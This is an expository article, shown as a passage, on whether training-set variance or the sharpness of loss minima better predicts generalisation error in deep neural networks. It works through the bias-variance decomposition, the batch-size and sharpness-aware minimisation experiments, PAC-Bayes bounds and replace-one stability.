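# Training-set variance and sharpness of minima as predictors of generalisation error in deep networks

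## Generalisation, variance across training sets, and the shape of the loss

Generalisation is a trained model's ability to predict well on data outside its training set. Deep neural networks differ widely in this ability even when they fit their training data equally well, and researchers have looked for measurable properties that predict it. Much of this work concerns two candidates. One is the variability of the learned function, meaning how much its predictions change when the same kind of network is trained on another sample of data. The other is sharpness, meaning how quickly a trained network's fit to its training data worsens when its weights are changed slightly.

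### How training works

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as an image into an output such as a probability for each of ten classes. A training set is a finite collection of inputs with their correct labels, drawn from a source that could supply many more. A loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Squared error is one such loss. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The training loss is the average over the $n$ training examples:

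$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(w)$$

where $w$ stands for all the weights and $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$.

Training is a search for weights that make $L$ small. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Computing it over the whole training set at every step is slow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) therefore estimates it from a small random batch of examples, the mini-batch $B_k$, and updates the weights by

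$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \alpha_k \, \frac{1}{|B_k|}\sum_{i\in B_k}\nabla \ell_i(w_k)$$

where the learning rate $\alpha_k$ sets the length of the step. A typical mini-batch holds 32 to 512 examples, according to Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. A minimum is a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the training loss. Large networks have a great many minima, and the one that SGD approaches depends on where it started and on which mini-batches came in which order.

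### Test error and the generalisation gap

A low training loss is weak evidence of a good model because the training procedure selected the model using the same data on which that loss is measured (*Algorithmic Stability I*, 2026). Test error avoids this problem because it is the trained network's average error on fresh data from the same source. In practice, researchers estimate it on examples held out of training. The generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss.

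Test error and the gap between training and test error can move in opposite directions. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes. Before training, such a network can only guess, so it gets about 90% of both training and test images wrong and its gap is zero. After training, it made no errors on the training images and got 10.95% of the test images wrong. Test error fell by about 79 percentage points, while the gap rose from zero to 10.95 points. Zhang and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on random labels. It fitted every label but got 90.22% of test images wrong, about as many as an untrained network, with a gap of 90 points instead of zero.

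The same divergence appears in recent language models. In *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026), the training loss was 1.004 and the held-out loss 0.997 at step 300, a gap of −0.007. At the end of training, at step 6,336, they were 0.290 and 0.470, a gap of 0.180. Someone who chose the checkpoint with the smaller gap would keep the one from step 300, even though its held-out loss is more than twice as high.

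For a classifier with no training errors, the test error rate equals the gap between test and training error rates, so a finding about one applies to the other. The two differ when training stops before the training error reaches zero, as it commonly does on large datasets. Terminology also varies between sources. Textbooks often use "generalisation error" for the expected loss on new data, whereas Zhang and colleagues use it for the difference between training and test error. Keskar and colleagues use "generalization gap" for the drop in test accuracy when one trains with large batches instead of small ones.

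### Four things that can vary

Papers on this subject use the terms "noise", "stability" and "variance" for quite different experiments. It helps to ask what the experimenter changes and what they hold fixed.

| What changes | What stays fixed | What one observes | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training sample | The procedure and the sample size | The prediction at a fixed input | Training-set variance |
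| The random seed | The training sample | The prediction at a fixed input | Seed variance |
| The mini-batch | The training sample and the current weights | The gradient | Gradient covariance |
| The weights of one network | The training sample | The training loss | Sharpness |

Measuring training-set variance or seed variance requires retraining the network, but one can compute gradient covariance and sharpness from a single checkpoint.

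The seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. Changing it normally changes the initial weights, the order of the mini-batches and any random distortion of the training images, but practice varies. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), the seed controls initial weights and data order in one set of experiments and only initial weights in the others. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) acknowledges that its three seeds all gave the same data order, because the code never passed the seed to the shuffling routine.

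For a language model with 300 million weights, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives a standard deviation in final loss of 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did, with five runs per condition. Changing either one alone produced most of the spread seen when both changed. These figures don't measure seed variance in the strict sense, which is variance in the predictions. Two networks can reach the same loss and still make their mistakes on different inputs.

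Mini-batches enter the subject twice. Over a whole run, their order is part of the seed. At a single step, with the weights held still, different mini-batches give different gradients because the examples in them pull in different directions. The gradient covariance measures that spread:

$$C(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\nabla \ell_i - \nabla L\big)\big(\nabla \ell_i - \nabla L\big)^{\top}$$

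The gradient of a mini-batch of $B$ examples drawn independently from the training set has covariance $C/B$, so a batch ten times larger has a tenth of the noise variance.

### Noise, bias and variance

For squared error there is an exact relation between variability and test error. Fix an input $x$. Let $y$ be a fresh label at $x$ and $\bar y$ the average of such labels. Let $h$ be the prediction from one training run and $\bar h$ its average over all training sets and seeds. Then

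$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}(y-h)^2}_{\text{test error}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(y-\bar y)^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(\bar h-\bar y)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(h-\bar h)^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

To see why, write $y-h$ as $(y-\bar y)+(\bar y-\bar h)+(\bar h-h)$ and square it. The cross terms average to zero because the noise in a fresh label has mean zero and is independent of the training run, and $\bar h-h$ has mean zero by construction. Averaging over inputs gives the test error of the procedure as a whole. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat brought this decomposition into machine learning in 1992 (Neal, 2019, *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*).

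Noise and squared bias cannot be negative, so the variance cannot exceed the squared test error, and a procedure with very high variance must have a high test error. Low variance does not guarantee low error, however, because a network that returns the same constant whatever its training data has zero variance and may be wrong everywhere. The formula also does not include the training loss, so on its own it gives no information about the generalisation gap.

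Cross-entropy and the plain error rate have no such tidy sum. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, prove a weaker link: the classification error is at most four times the squared error. They also split the variance by its origin, using the law of total variance. With $S$ for the training sample and $O$ for the seed,

$$\mathrm{Var}(h) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_S\big(\mathbb{E}_O[h\mid S]\big)}_{\text{due to the training sample}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{Var}_O(h\mid S)\big]}_{\text{due to the seed}}$$

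We average the predictions over seeds for each training set and measure how much those averages differ between training sets. We then measure how much the predictions for each training set scatter around their average.

Suppose a network predicts the noon temperature from morning readings. For one particular morning, the predictions from three training sets and two seeds are these, in degrees:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average |
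|---|---|---|---|
| Training set A | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Training set B | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Training set C | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Average | 10 | 10 | 10 |

We treat these six runs as all the runs there are. The averages for A, B and C differ from the overall average by −2, 0 and +2, so the variance due to the training sample is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 ≈ 2.67. The variances within the three sets are 1, 4 and 1, so the variance due to the seed is their average, 2. The total variance is 4.67. If the true average temperature after such a morning is 11 degrees, the squared bias is 1, and if the actual temperature varies around that average with variance 0.5, the expected squared error is 0.5 + 1 + 4.67 = 6.17.

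Grouping the same six predictions by seed gives a different split. Both seeds average 10, so the seed appears to contribute nothing, and the variance across training sets within each seed is 4.67, the whole total. The seed's share has gone from 2 to 0 because its effect depends on the training set. Changing from seed 1 to seed 2 raises the prediction by 2 degrees on A and C and lowers it by 4 on B. Statisticians call this an interaction, and each way of grouping assigns it to a different source.

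Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed the ambiguity by giving the interaction its own term. Here the terms are 2.67 for the training sample alone, 0 for the seed alone and 2 for the interaction. They calculated the terms exactly for a simplified network with a random, frozen first layer. When such a network has just enough units to fit its training data, and no penalty on large weights, its variance grows without limit. This growth is entirely in the interaction term, which one grouping counts as sampling variance and the other counts as seed variance. Lin and Dobriban (2020), in *What Causes the Test Error?*, used different mathematics to study a related family of two-layer networks and similarly found that the interaction can be larger than the separate effect of either source.

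*The FID Lottery* (2026) reports how much a standard image-quality score varied between training runs of image generators. The standard deviation was 0.438 when all sources of randomness varied, 0.336 when only the noise added during training varied, 0.294 when only the initial weights varied and 0.221 when only the data order varied. The variances (squared standard deviations) for the three separate sources add up to 0.248, more than the 0.192 for everything together. An interaction between the sources would produce such an excess, because varying one source at a time counts the interaction more than once. Retraining with every seed fixed still left a standard deviation of 0.047, since parallel processors do not always add numbers in the same order.

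Measuring training-set variance requires training many networks, and small experiments overstate it. Averaging over two seeds per training set leaves half of the variance due to the seed, which adds to the measured variance between sets. Neal and colleagues trained 100 networks at each width to separate the two sources of variance. Independent training sets are also hard to obtain. Resampling one dataset produces sets that share examples, while splitting it into disjoint sets leaves each network with much less data.

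### Measures for classifiers

*Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training* (Johnson and Zhang, 2023) defines counterparts of the two variance terms for classifiers, whose outputs are probabilities. It replaces squared differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c\log(p_c/q_c)$, which is zero when two sets of class probabilities match and grows as they separate. Inconsistency measures seed variance as the average divergence between two networks trained on the same data with different seeds. Instability measures training-set variance as the divergence between the seed-averaged outputs for two independent training sets. Computing either one requires fresh inputs but not their labels.

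A cruder measure is disagreement, the share of inputs on which two trained networks predict different classes. It ignores confidence. If one network gives "cat" a probability of 51% and another gives it 99%, with "dog" the only alternative, they agree, though the divergence is about 1.57. If they give "cat" 51% and 49%, they disagree, though the divergence is less than 0.001. A calibrated ensemble is a set of trained networks whose vote shares match the true frequencies of the labels. For example, 70% of the inputs on which 70% of the networks vote "cat" are cats.

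### Curvature

Sharpness is easiest to see with a single weight. Near a minimum $w^*$ the training loss often looks like a parabola,

$$L(w) \approx L(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,(w-w^*)^2$$

where $a$ is the second derivative, or curvature. If $a = 2$, moving the weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01. If $a = 200$, the same move raises it by 1. The intuition that connects this with generalisation is that the loss on fresh data has nearly the same shape but a slightly shifted minimum, and a given shift costs more in a narrow valley than in a wide one. How far the minimum shifts is a separate matter, which the curvature alone does not settle.

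With many weights, the second derivatives form a matrix, the Hessian, with entries $H_{ij} = \partial^2 L/\partial w_i\,\partial w_j$. Moving the weights from a minimum by a small vector $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$. The eigenvectors of $H$ are perpendicular directions in the space of weights, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its direction. Among all steps of length $\varepsilon$, the greatest rise is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\varepsilon^2$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. For the two-weight loss $100w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the eigenvalues are 200 and 2, so the minimum is sharp along $w_1$ and flat along $w_2$. Some researchers use $\lambda_{\max}$ as their measure of sharpness. Others use the sum of the eigenvalues, which reflects the average rise over random directions, and others search directly for the largest rise within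 a small region around the solution.

A reparametrisation changes how a network's weights are written but leaves its function the same. It can change the Hessian, which depends on the weights, but it does not change any kind of prediction variance, because prediction variance depends only on the functions that the weights produce.

### Three positions

Keskar and colleagues argue that networks tend to generalise worse when training ends in a sharp minimum than when it ends in a flat one. Johnson and Zhang argue that the variability of the learned function predicts generalisation more reliably, and that a network's outputs can become more consistent and its generalisation gap can shrink while its minimum stays relatively sharp. Other researchers argue that sharpness and variability must be combined, because the effect of a new sample on a trained network depends on both the curvature $H$ and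 the differences between examples recorded in $C$.

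## The case that flat minima generalise better

### Fewer bits for a flat minimum

The oldest argument for flat minima is that they let us specify a network's weights less precisely. At a sharp minimum, a small rounding error spoils the fit, so the weights need many digits, whereas a few are enough at a flat minimum. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built a training method on this idea in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994) and published a longer account, *Flat Minima*, in 1997.

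They first fix a level of training error that counts as tolerable. Each weight $w_i$ then gets a tolerance $\Delta w_i$, chosen so that all the weights can move by up to their own tolerances at once without pushing the training error over that level. The tolerances mark out a box around the solution. The number of bits needed to describe the weights is, apart from a constant,

$$B = -\sum_i \log_2 \Delta w_i$$

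A weight with a tolerance of 0.001 costs about 10 bits, and one with a tolerance of 0.1 costs 3.3.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber linked short descriptions to good predictions through the principle of minimum description length, which favours models that take few bits to state. A counting argument shows why this is reasonable. Suppose we fix a code, before seeing any data, that turns each string of $b$ bits into a network. The code covers at most $2^b$ networks. A network whose true error rate is above $\varepsilon$ classifies $n$ independent examples all correctly with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so the chance that at least one such network in the code does so is below $2^b(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For 50,000 examples and an error rate of 10%, this bound is about $2^{b-7600}$. A network that takes 7,000 bits to state and fits every example therefore almost certainly has a true error rate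 of at most 10%. For a network that takes a million bits, the bound is far above 1 and gives no guarantee.

This is a demanding standard for a network with a million weights, because nearly all of them would have to take no bits to describe. Something like that happened in Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's first experiment. They trained small networks on 200 noisy points to decide whether a point's first coordinate was positive, a task on which the noise keeps any classifier from getting below 9.27% error. For ten of the networks, they added $B$ to the training error, with a multiplier that they adjusted during training to keep that error tolerable or falling. These networks exceeded the 9.27% floor by 0.08 percentage points on average, while ten ordinary networks with the same initial weights exceeded it by 1.22. Only one hidden unit stayed active in the networks trained with $B$. On the description-length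 view, crediting this result to a smaller network is the same as crediting it to flatness, since an unused weight tolerates any change.

### A shifted copy of the training loss

Treating the test loss as a shifted copy of the training loss also gives a formula for the cost of sharpness. If the shift is a vector $s$, the test loss at the training minimum exceeds its own lowest value by about $\tfrac12 s^\top H s$. If the shift is random, with variance $\tau^2$ along every direction, the average excess is

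$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the eigenvalues. This is one reason to measure sharpness by the trace. For the loss $100w_1^2+w_2^2$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the excess is 1.01, and the sharp direction contributes 1.00 of it.

The calculation assumes that the minimum shifts as far along sharp directions as along flat ones, but it might well shift less along the sharp ones.

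### Large and small batches

In 2016, Keskar and colleagues gave the idea its best-known experimental support. Practitioners wanted to train with large batches, because many processors can share the work on each, but had noticed that the resulting networks did worse on test data. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and with batches of 10% of the training set (5,000 images for CIFAR-10). For both batch sizes they used Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step length for each weight. They trained each network at each batch size from five random starting points until the loss stopped improving.

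Computing the Hessian's eigenvalues was too expensive, so they measured sharpness by searching near the solution for the worst training loss they could find:

$$\phi(w) = 100 \times \frac{\max_{z \in \mathcal{C}_\epsilon} L(w + Az) - L(w)}{1 + L(w)}$$

In the simplest version, $A$ is the identity matrix, so $z$ is the change to the weights. The box $\mathcal{C}_\epsilon$ lets weight $w_i$ move by at most $\epsilon(|w_i|+1)$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, a weight of 3 can move by 0.004 and a weight of 0 by 0.001. The "+1" lets weights near zero move. Ten iterations of L-BFGS-B, an optimisation algorithm that respects such limits and estimates curvature from successive gradients, were used to search for the maximum. They rarely reach it, so the measured value is a lower bound. Dividing by $1 + L(w)$ expresses the rise relative to the loss when the loss is large, and avoids dividing by a number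 near zero when the loss is small. The factor of 100 turns the result into a percentage.

These are the averages over five runs, with $\epsilon = 0.001$:

| Network and data | Test accuracy, batch of 256 | Test accuracy, batch of 10% | Sharpness, batch of 256 | Sharpness, batch of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, fully connected, handwritten digits | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| F2, fully connected, speech | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 310.64 |
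| C1, shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| C2, deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925.32 |
| C3, shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| C4, deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.83 | 421.84 |

Training accuracy was above 98% in every case, so a poorer fit to the training data explains little of the difference. If the training loss of C1 is close to zero, a sharpness of 707 after large-batch training means that the worst tiny change found to the weights raises the loss by about 7. After small-batch training, the worst change raises it by about 0.3. For comparison, a network that guesses at random among ten classes has a loss of about 2.3.

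A single unusually steep direction could produce a large maximum, so Keskar and colleagues repeated the search with $A$ as a random matrix of 100 columns, which confines the changes to a random 100-dimensional subspace of the weights. The values were smaller but the contrast remained, with 2.18 against 137.25 on C1 and 6.05 against 72.99 on C4. They also found that the loss around large-batch solutions rises steeply only within a small subspace, about 5% of the dimensions in their example, and is fairly flat elsewhere.

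Their explanation is that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of narrow valleys until they reach one too wide for the noise to push them out. To test this, they trained with batches of 256 for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) and saved the weights after each one. They then trained with large batches for another 100 epochs from each saved point. Runs from the first few saved points ended in sharp solutions with poor test accuracy, while runs from later points ended in flatter solutions and did better. Large batches therefore do no harm once small batches have brought the network to a good region. But the small-batch epochs may have improved other things besides flatness, such as how far the weights had moved from their starting point, which was 3 to 10 times as far in small-batch training as in large-batch training.

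The table is strong evidence that batch size affects both sharpness and test accuracy, but weaker evidence that one causes the other. Sharpness also poorly predicts how much accuracy a network loses. On F1, sharpness rose 167-fold and accuracy fell by 0.22 points, while on C3, sharpness rose ninefold and accuracy fell by 3.13 points.

In Keskar and colleagues' attempts to repair large-batch training, accuracy also sometimes improved while the minima stayed sharp. With data augmentation (randomly flipping, rotating and shifting the training images), large-batch networks beat the small-batch baseline on C2 (90.26% against 89.82%) and C4 (65.88% against 63.05%), but their sharpness was still 469 and 271 respectively. "Conservative" training, which takes several steps on each batch and penalises moving far from the current weights, raised large-batch accuracy on F2 from 59.45% to 61.94%, while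 sharpness tripled from 311 to 928. Adversarial training, which adds examples built to fool the network, improved neither accuracy nor sharpness.

A similar association appears when the optimiser changes instead of the batch size. In *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026) compared AdamW, a variant of Adam, to SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next. SGD reached flatter solutions with smaller generalisation gaps at every learning rate they tried.

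### From tolerance of noise to a bound on test error

The PAC-Bayes framework (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") turns the intuition about flatness into a theorem. It replaces a single trained network with a distribution of networks whose weights are $w + \nu$, where $w$ is the vector of trained weights and $\nu$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each weight. Before seeing the data, we choose a reference distribution, called the prior. If the trained distribution is close to the prior, training cannot have adapted it much to the particular training sample, so its training and test losses must be similar. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how close the two distributions are. For a prior centred on zero with the same variance, it equals $\|w\|^2/2\sigma^2$, where $\|w\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights.

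Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, wrote the resulting bound in a form that separates out sharpness. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training set,

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[L_{\text{test}}(w+\nu)] \le L(w) + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\nu[L(w+\nu)] - L(w)}_{\text{expected sharpness}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\right)}$$

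The expected sharpness is the average rise in training loss under random noise, whereas Keskar and colleagues measure the worst-case rise. A larger $\sigma$ increases the expected sharpness but shrinks the last term. A flat minimum is useful because $\sigma$ can be large there without raising the training loss much.

Suppose there are 50,000 training examples, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\|w\|^2 = 100$. If a network tolerates noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, the bound's last term is 0.26. If it tolerates only $\sigma = 0.1$, the last term is 1.27, and the bound is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. With $\sigma = 0.5$ but $\|w\|^2 = 10{,}000$, the last term is 2.53, so the bound is uninformative even though the network tolerates as much noise as in the first case. The bound therefore depends on noise tolerance relative to the size of the weights. Similarly, the number of bits needed to describe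 a weight depends on its tolerance relative to the range of values it might take.

Neyshabur and colleagues showed in 2017 that leaving out the norm leads to wrong predictions. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with either true or random labels, always to zero training error. By Keskar and colleagues' measure, the larger networks were sharper when trained on random labels, as expected, but the smaller networks were sharper when trained on true labels, even though a network trained on random labels cannot generalise. They also trained networks on 10,000 correctly labelled images plus a varying number of randomly labelled ones. Test error rose with the number of random labels, and sharpness alone again tracked it badly. Sharpness and norm together did better, since networks with higher test error had larger norms at the same expected sharpness. The combined measure still failed on one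 test, in which networks with more hidden units kept improving on handwritten digits but the measure stopped improving at 128 units.

The bound also has limits as an explanation. It implies that a flat minimum with small weights must generalise, but it does not rule out a sharp minimum generalising too, since a large upper bound is compatible with a small error. It also applies to the average error over networks with noise added to their weights, whereas people use a single network.

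*Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (2025) removes the second limit for an idealised form of training. The Gibbs algorithm draws weights at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the training loss rises, and at low temperature it strongly prefers weights with a low loss. The bound holds with high probability for a single draw. It is tighter when networks with training error no higher than the drawn network's have a large total volume under the prior. A wide minimum contributes a lot of volume, which partly explains why wide minima generalise, but many narrow minima could add up to the same total.

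### Training for flatness

If flat minima generalise better, one can try to look for them directly. Keskar and colleagues considered minimising the worst loss within a small distance $\rho$ of the weights,

$$\min_w \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} L(w+\delta)$$

and judged it too expensive, because every step of training would contain a hard optimisation problem of its own. In 2021 Foret and colleagues made it affordable with an approximation called sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Each step goes as follows:

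1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss on a mini-batch at the current weights $w$.
2. Move a distance $\rho$ uphill, to $w + \rho\, g/\|g\|$. If the loss were a straight slope, this would be the worst point within that distance.
3. Compute the gradient again at this point, on the same mini-batch.
4. Go back to $w$ and take an ordinary downhill step using the second gradient.

The cost is two gradient computations per step instead of one.

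The two-weight loss $L(u,v) = \tfrac12(1+v^2)u^2$ shows how this leads to flatter minima. The loss is zero wherever $u = 0$, so the minima form the floor of a valley. The curvature across the valley is $1+v^2$, which is 10 at $v = 3$ and 1 at $v = 0$. Suppose training has reached $u = 0.01$, $v = 3$. The slope with respect to $v$ is $vu^2 = 0.0003$, so ordinary gradient descent hardly moves along the valley. With $\rho = 0.1$, SAM climbs the side of the valley to about $u = 0.11$, where the slope with respect to $v$ is 0.036, or 121 times as large. The downhill step therefore moves $v$ towards zero, where the valley is widest.

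*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAM improves results on vision tasks. This success is often taken as support for the flat-minimum view, but SAM affects more than final sharpness, because it changes every step of training, including the early steps when no minimum is near. Han and colleagues cite work from 2022 which found that SAM does not lead only to flatter minima. They add that directly rewarding their own measure of flatness does little for accuracy.

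Mini-batches raise a further doubt about whether SAM's benefit comes from flatness. To a first approximation, SAM adds $\rho$ times the length of the mini-batch gradient to the loss. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradient over the full training set is zero, but the gradients of individual examples usually are not. With batches of one example, SAM therefore penalises differences between the examples' gradients, which the gradient covariance $C$ measures. Any benefit could come from lower curvature, from smaller differences between these gradients, or from both.

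### Defences since 2025

Recent defenders of flatness mostly measure it relative to the size of the weights, because Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that rescaling a network's layers can change its sharpness without changing its function. Han and colleagues use *relative flatness*, which they compute for the last layer. For a single weight, it is the curvature multiplied by the squared weight, and despite the name, a low value means a flat solution. Dividing the weight by 10 and multiplying its input by 10 makes the curvature 100 times larger and the squared weight 100 times smaller, so the product stays the same.

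Han and colleagues argue that flatness in this sense is "potentially necessary" for generalisation. Part of their evidence comes from grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and learns to generalise only much later. They trained a small transformer on arithmetic with remainders for a million steps. The measure stayed high while the network was memorising and dropped sharply around the time it began to generalise.

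Their stronger evidence comes from changing the training loss to reward sharpness. Validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 ended at about 60% with the reward, compared with about 78% at best without it. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, accuracy was 38% with the reward and 43% at best without it. In other runs they removed the reward partway through training. Accuracy recovered, and on CIFAR-10 the sharpness measure fell from 2,210 to 1.91.

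This experiment manipulates sharpness itself, unlike the comparison of batch sizes. But "necessary" is too strong for the result, because a network with 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, generalises a good deal. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from a conflict between the reward and cross-entropy rather than from sharpness. As Han and colleagues acknowledge, the reward has a strong effect only when the network is uncertain, whereas cross-entropy favours confident correct predictions. The recovery is hard to interpret because they added standard regularisation techniques when they removed the reward. Besides flatness, their theory requires that the learned features represent new data well and that small changes in those features do not change the correct label.

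Taleghani and colleagues developed a version of the measure for convolutional networks in March 2026. It applies to networks that average their features over the whole image just before the final classification, as many modern designs do. For a single image, the trace of the last layer's Hessian is then exactly

$$\mathrm{tr}(H) = \Big(\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\Big)\,\|\bar\phi\|^2$$

where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$ and $\bar\phi$ is the averaged feature vector. Their measure also weights each class's term by the squared size of that class's weights. They trained 84 versions of a network called ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different optimisers, learning rates, batch sizes and seeds. The rank correlation between the measure and the generalisation gap was 0.76, where 1 would mean that both put the networks in the same order. For two other designs it was much lower, at 0.44 for DenseNet-121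 and 0.12 for VGG-16.

One reason for caution is that the measure partly reflects the network's confidence. With two classes, the sum in brackets is 0.48 when the network gives one class a probability of 60%, and 0.02 when it gives one class 99%. Data augmentation causes a more serious problem. Without it, the measure averaged 2.51 and test accuracy was 73.5%. With random crops and flips, both rose, to 4.33 and 82.1%. Among networks trained with the same kind of augmentation, the flatter ones tended to generalise better, with rank correlations between 0.58 and 0.73. The measure can therefore help compare networks trained in the same way, but it misleads when their training data were treated differently. Much the same pattern had appeared ten years earlier in Keskar and colleagues' augmented networks.

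Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) give the most precise defence, a set of theorems in *Flatness and Generalization*. They study two-layer networks that fit their training data perfectly, on problems where the label depends on only a few directions in the input space. They measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, which is subject to the rescaling objection, and ask how far rescaling can lower it.

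If a hidden unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, we can multiply its incoming weights by $\alpha$ and divide its outgoing weight by $\alpha$ without changing the network's function. The unit's contribution to the trace becomes $\alpha^2 p + q/\alpha^2$, where $p$ comes from the outgoing weight and $q$ from the incoming ones. This can grow without limit but cannot fall below $2\sqrt{pq}$. For example, if $p = 1$ and $q = 100$, the contribution is 101 before rescaling and can be reduced to 20 at most. Because of this lower bound, rescaling cannot make every bad solution look flat, although it can make a good one look arbitrarily sharp.

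Vardhan and colleagues prove that this floor separates good solutions from one natural class of bad ones, those whose hidden units point almost at right angles to the directions that matter. Even after the best rescaling, the sharpness of such a solution exceeds the floor by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$ for this kind of unit, or roughly 100 with 10,000 examples. They also prove that every solution within a constant factor of the floor has a test loss that shrinks as the training set grows. This second proof assumes that a small network of the same kind can reproduce the labels almost exactly and that there is very little noise. When the number of hidden units is proportional to $n$, the standard deviation of the noise must fall faster than $1/n$. With more noise, all perfect fits become about as sharp as the bad ones.

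The theorems therefore show only that the *flattest* solutions generalise under these conditions, and they guarantee nothing about solutions that are merely flat. Other researchers have constructed problems with discrete inputs in which even some of the flattest solutions generalise badly. In Vardhan and colleagues' own simulations, the flattest solution also had a high test loss when the label depended on half of the 100 input directions. Outside a few special models, no one has proved that SAM or gradient descent with large steps reaches the flattest solutions, so it remains open whether the result applies to the networks people train.

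## The case that variability of the learned function reveals poor generalisation

### Replacing one training example

The main rival to the flat-minimum argument starts from the training data rather than from the weights of a single trained network. A network that has overfitted relies too heavily on its particular training examples, so its predictions ought to change when we train it on different ones. One version of this idea gives an exact equation for the generalisation gap.

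Let $S=(z_1,\dots,z_n)$ be the training set, where each $z_i$ is an input with its label. Let $A(S)$ be the network that training produces and $\ell(A(S),z)$ its loss on an example $z$. Draw one more example $z'$ from the same source, and let $S^{(i)}$ be the training set with $z'$ in place of $z_i$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{test}}-L_{\text{train}}\big]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(A(S^{(i)}),z_i\big)-\ell\big(A(S),z_i\big)\Big]$$

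The right-hand side is the average increase in loss on a training example when we replace that example with a fresh one and retrain.

The proof starts from the expected test loss, which is $\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(S),z')$ because $z'$ was not used to train $A(S)$. All $n+1$ examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, so swapping $z_i$ and $z'$ does not change this expectation. After the swap, the network is $A(S^{(i)})$ and the test example is $z_i$, so the expected test loss is also $\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(S^{(i)}),z_i)$ for every $i$. Subtracting the expected training loss gives the identity. It holds for any network, loss and optimiser, with the expectation also taken over seeds.

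Bousquet and Elisseeff made this kind of argument a standard tool in *Stability and Generalization* (2002), which is about algorithmic stability, or how little the result of training depends on any single example. Their best-known bounds require uniform stability, which means that removing one example from any training set never changes the loss on any example by more than a small amount $\beta$. In 2010, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built a theory of learnability on the weaker, average form of replace-one stability that appears in the identity.

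For deep networks, the average form of stability is the useful one. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the same architecture had a gap between training and test accuracy of about 11 points on true labels and 90 on random ones. Because $\beta$ has to cover every training set, including randomly labelled ones, it must be large, and a bound based on it cannot explain the 11-point gap. The average depends on the data distribution, so it can be small for true labels and large for random ones.

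For a network that fits every training label, the right-hand side is the share of examples that it gets wrong once we have replaced them and retrained. Computing this share takes labels and a great deal of retraining, and a held-out test set gives the same number with far less computation. The identity is therefore useful mainly for showing that the gap is a kind of sensitivity to the training data, not for measuring it.

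### From the replaced example to fresh inputs

The identity concerns the loss at a training example after we replace only that example, whereas we measure training-set variance at fresh inputs after replacing the whole training set. The identity therefore does not imply that training-set variance equals the generalisation gap, or even tracks it.

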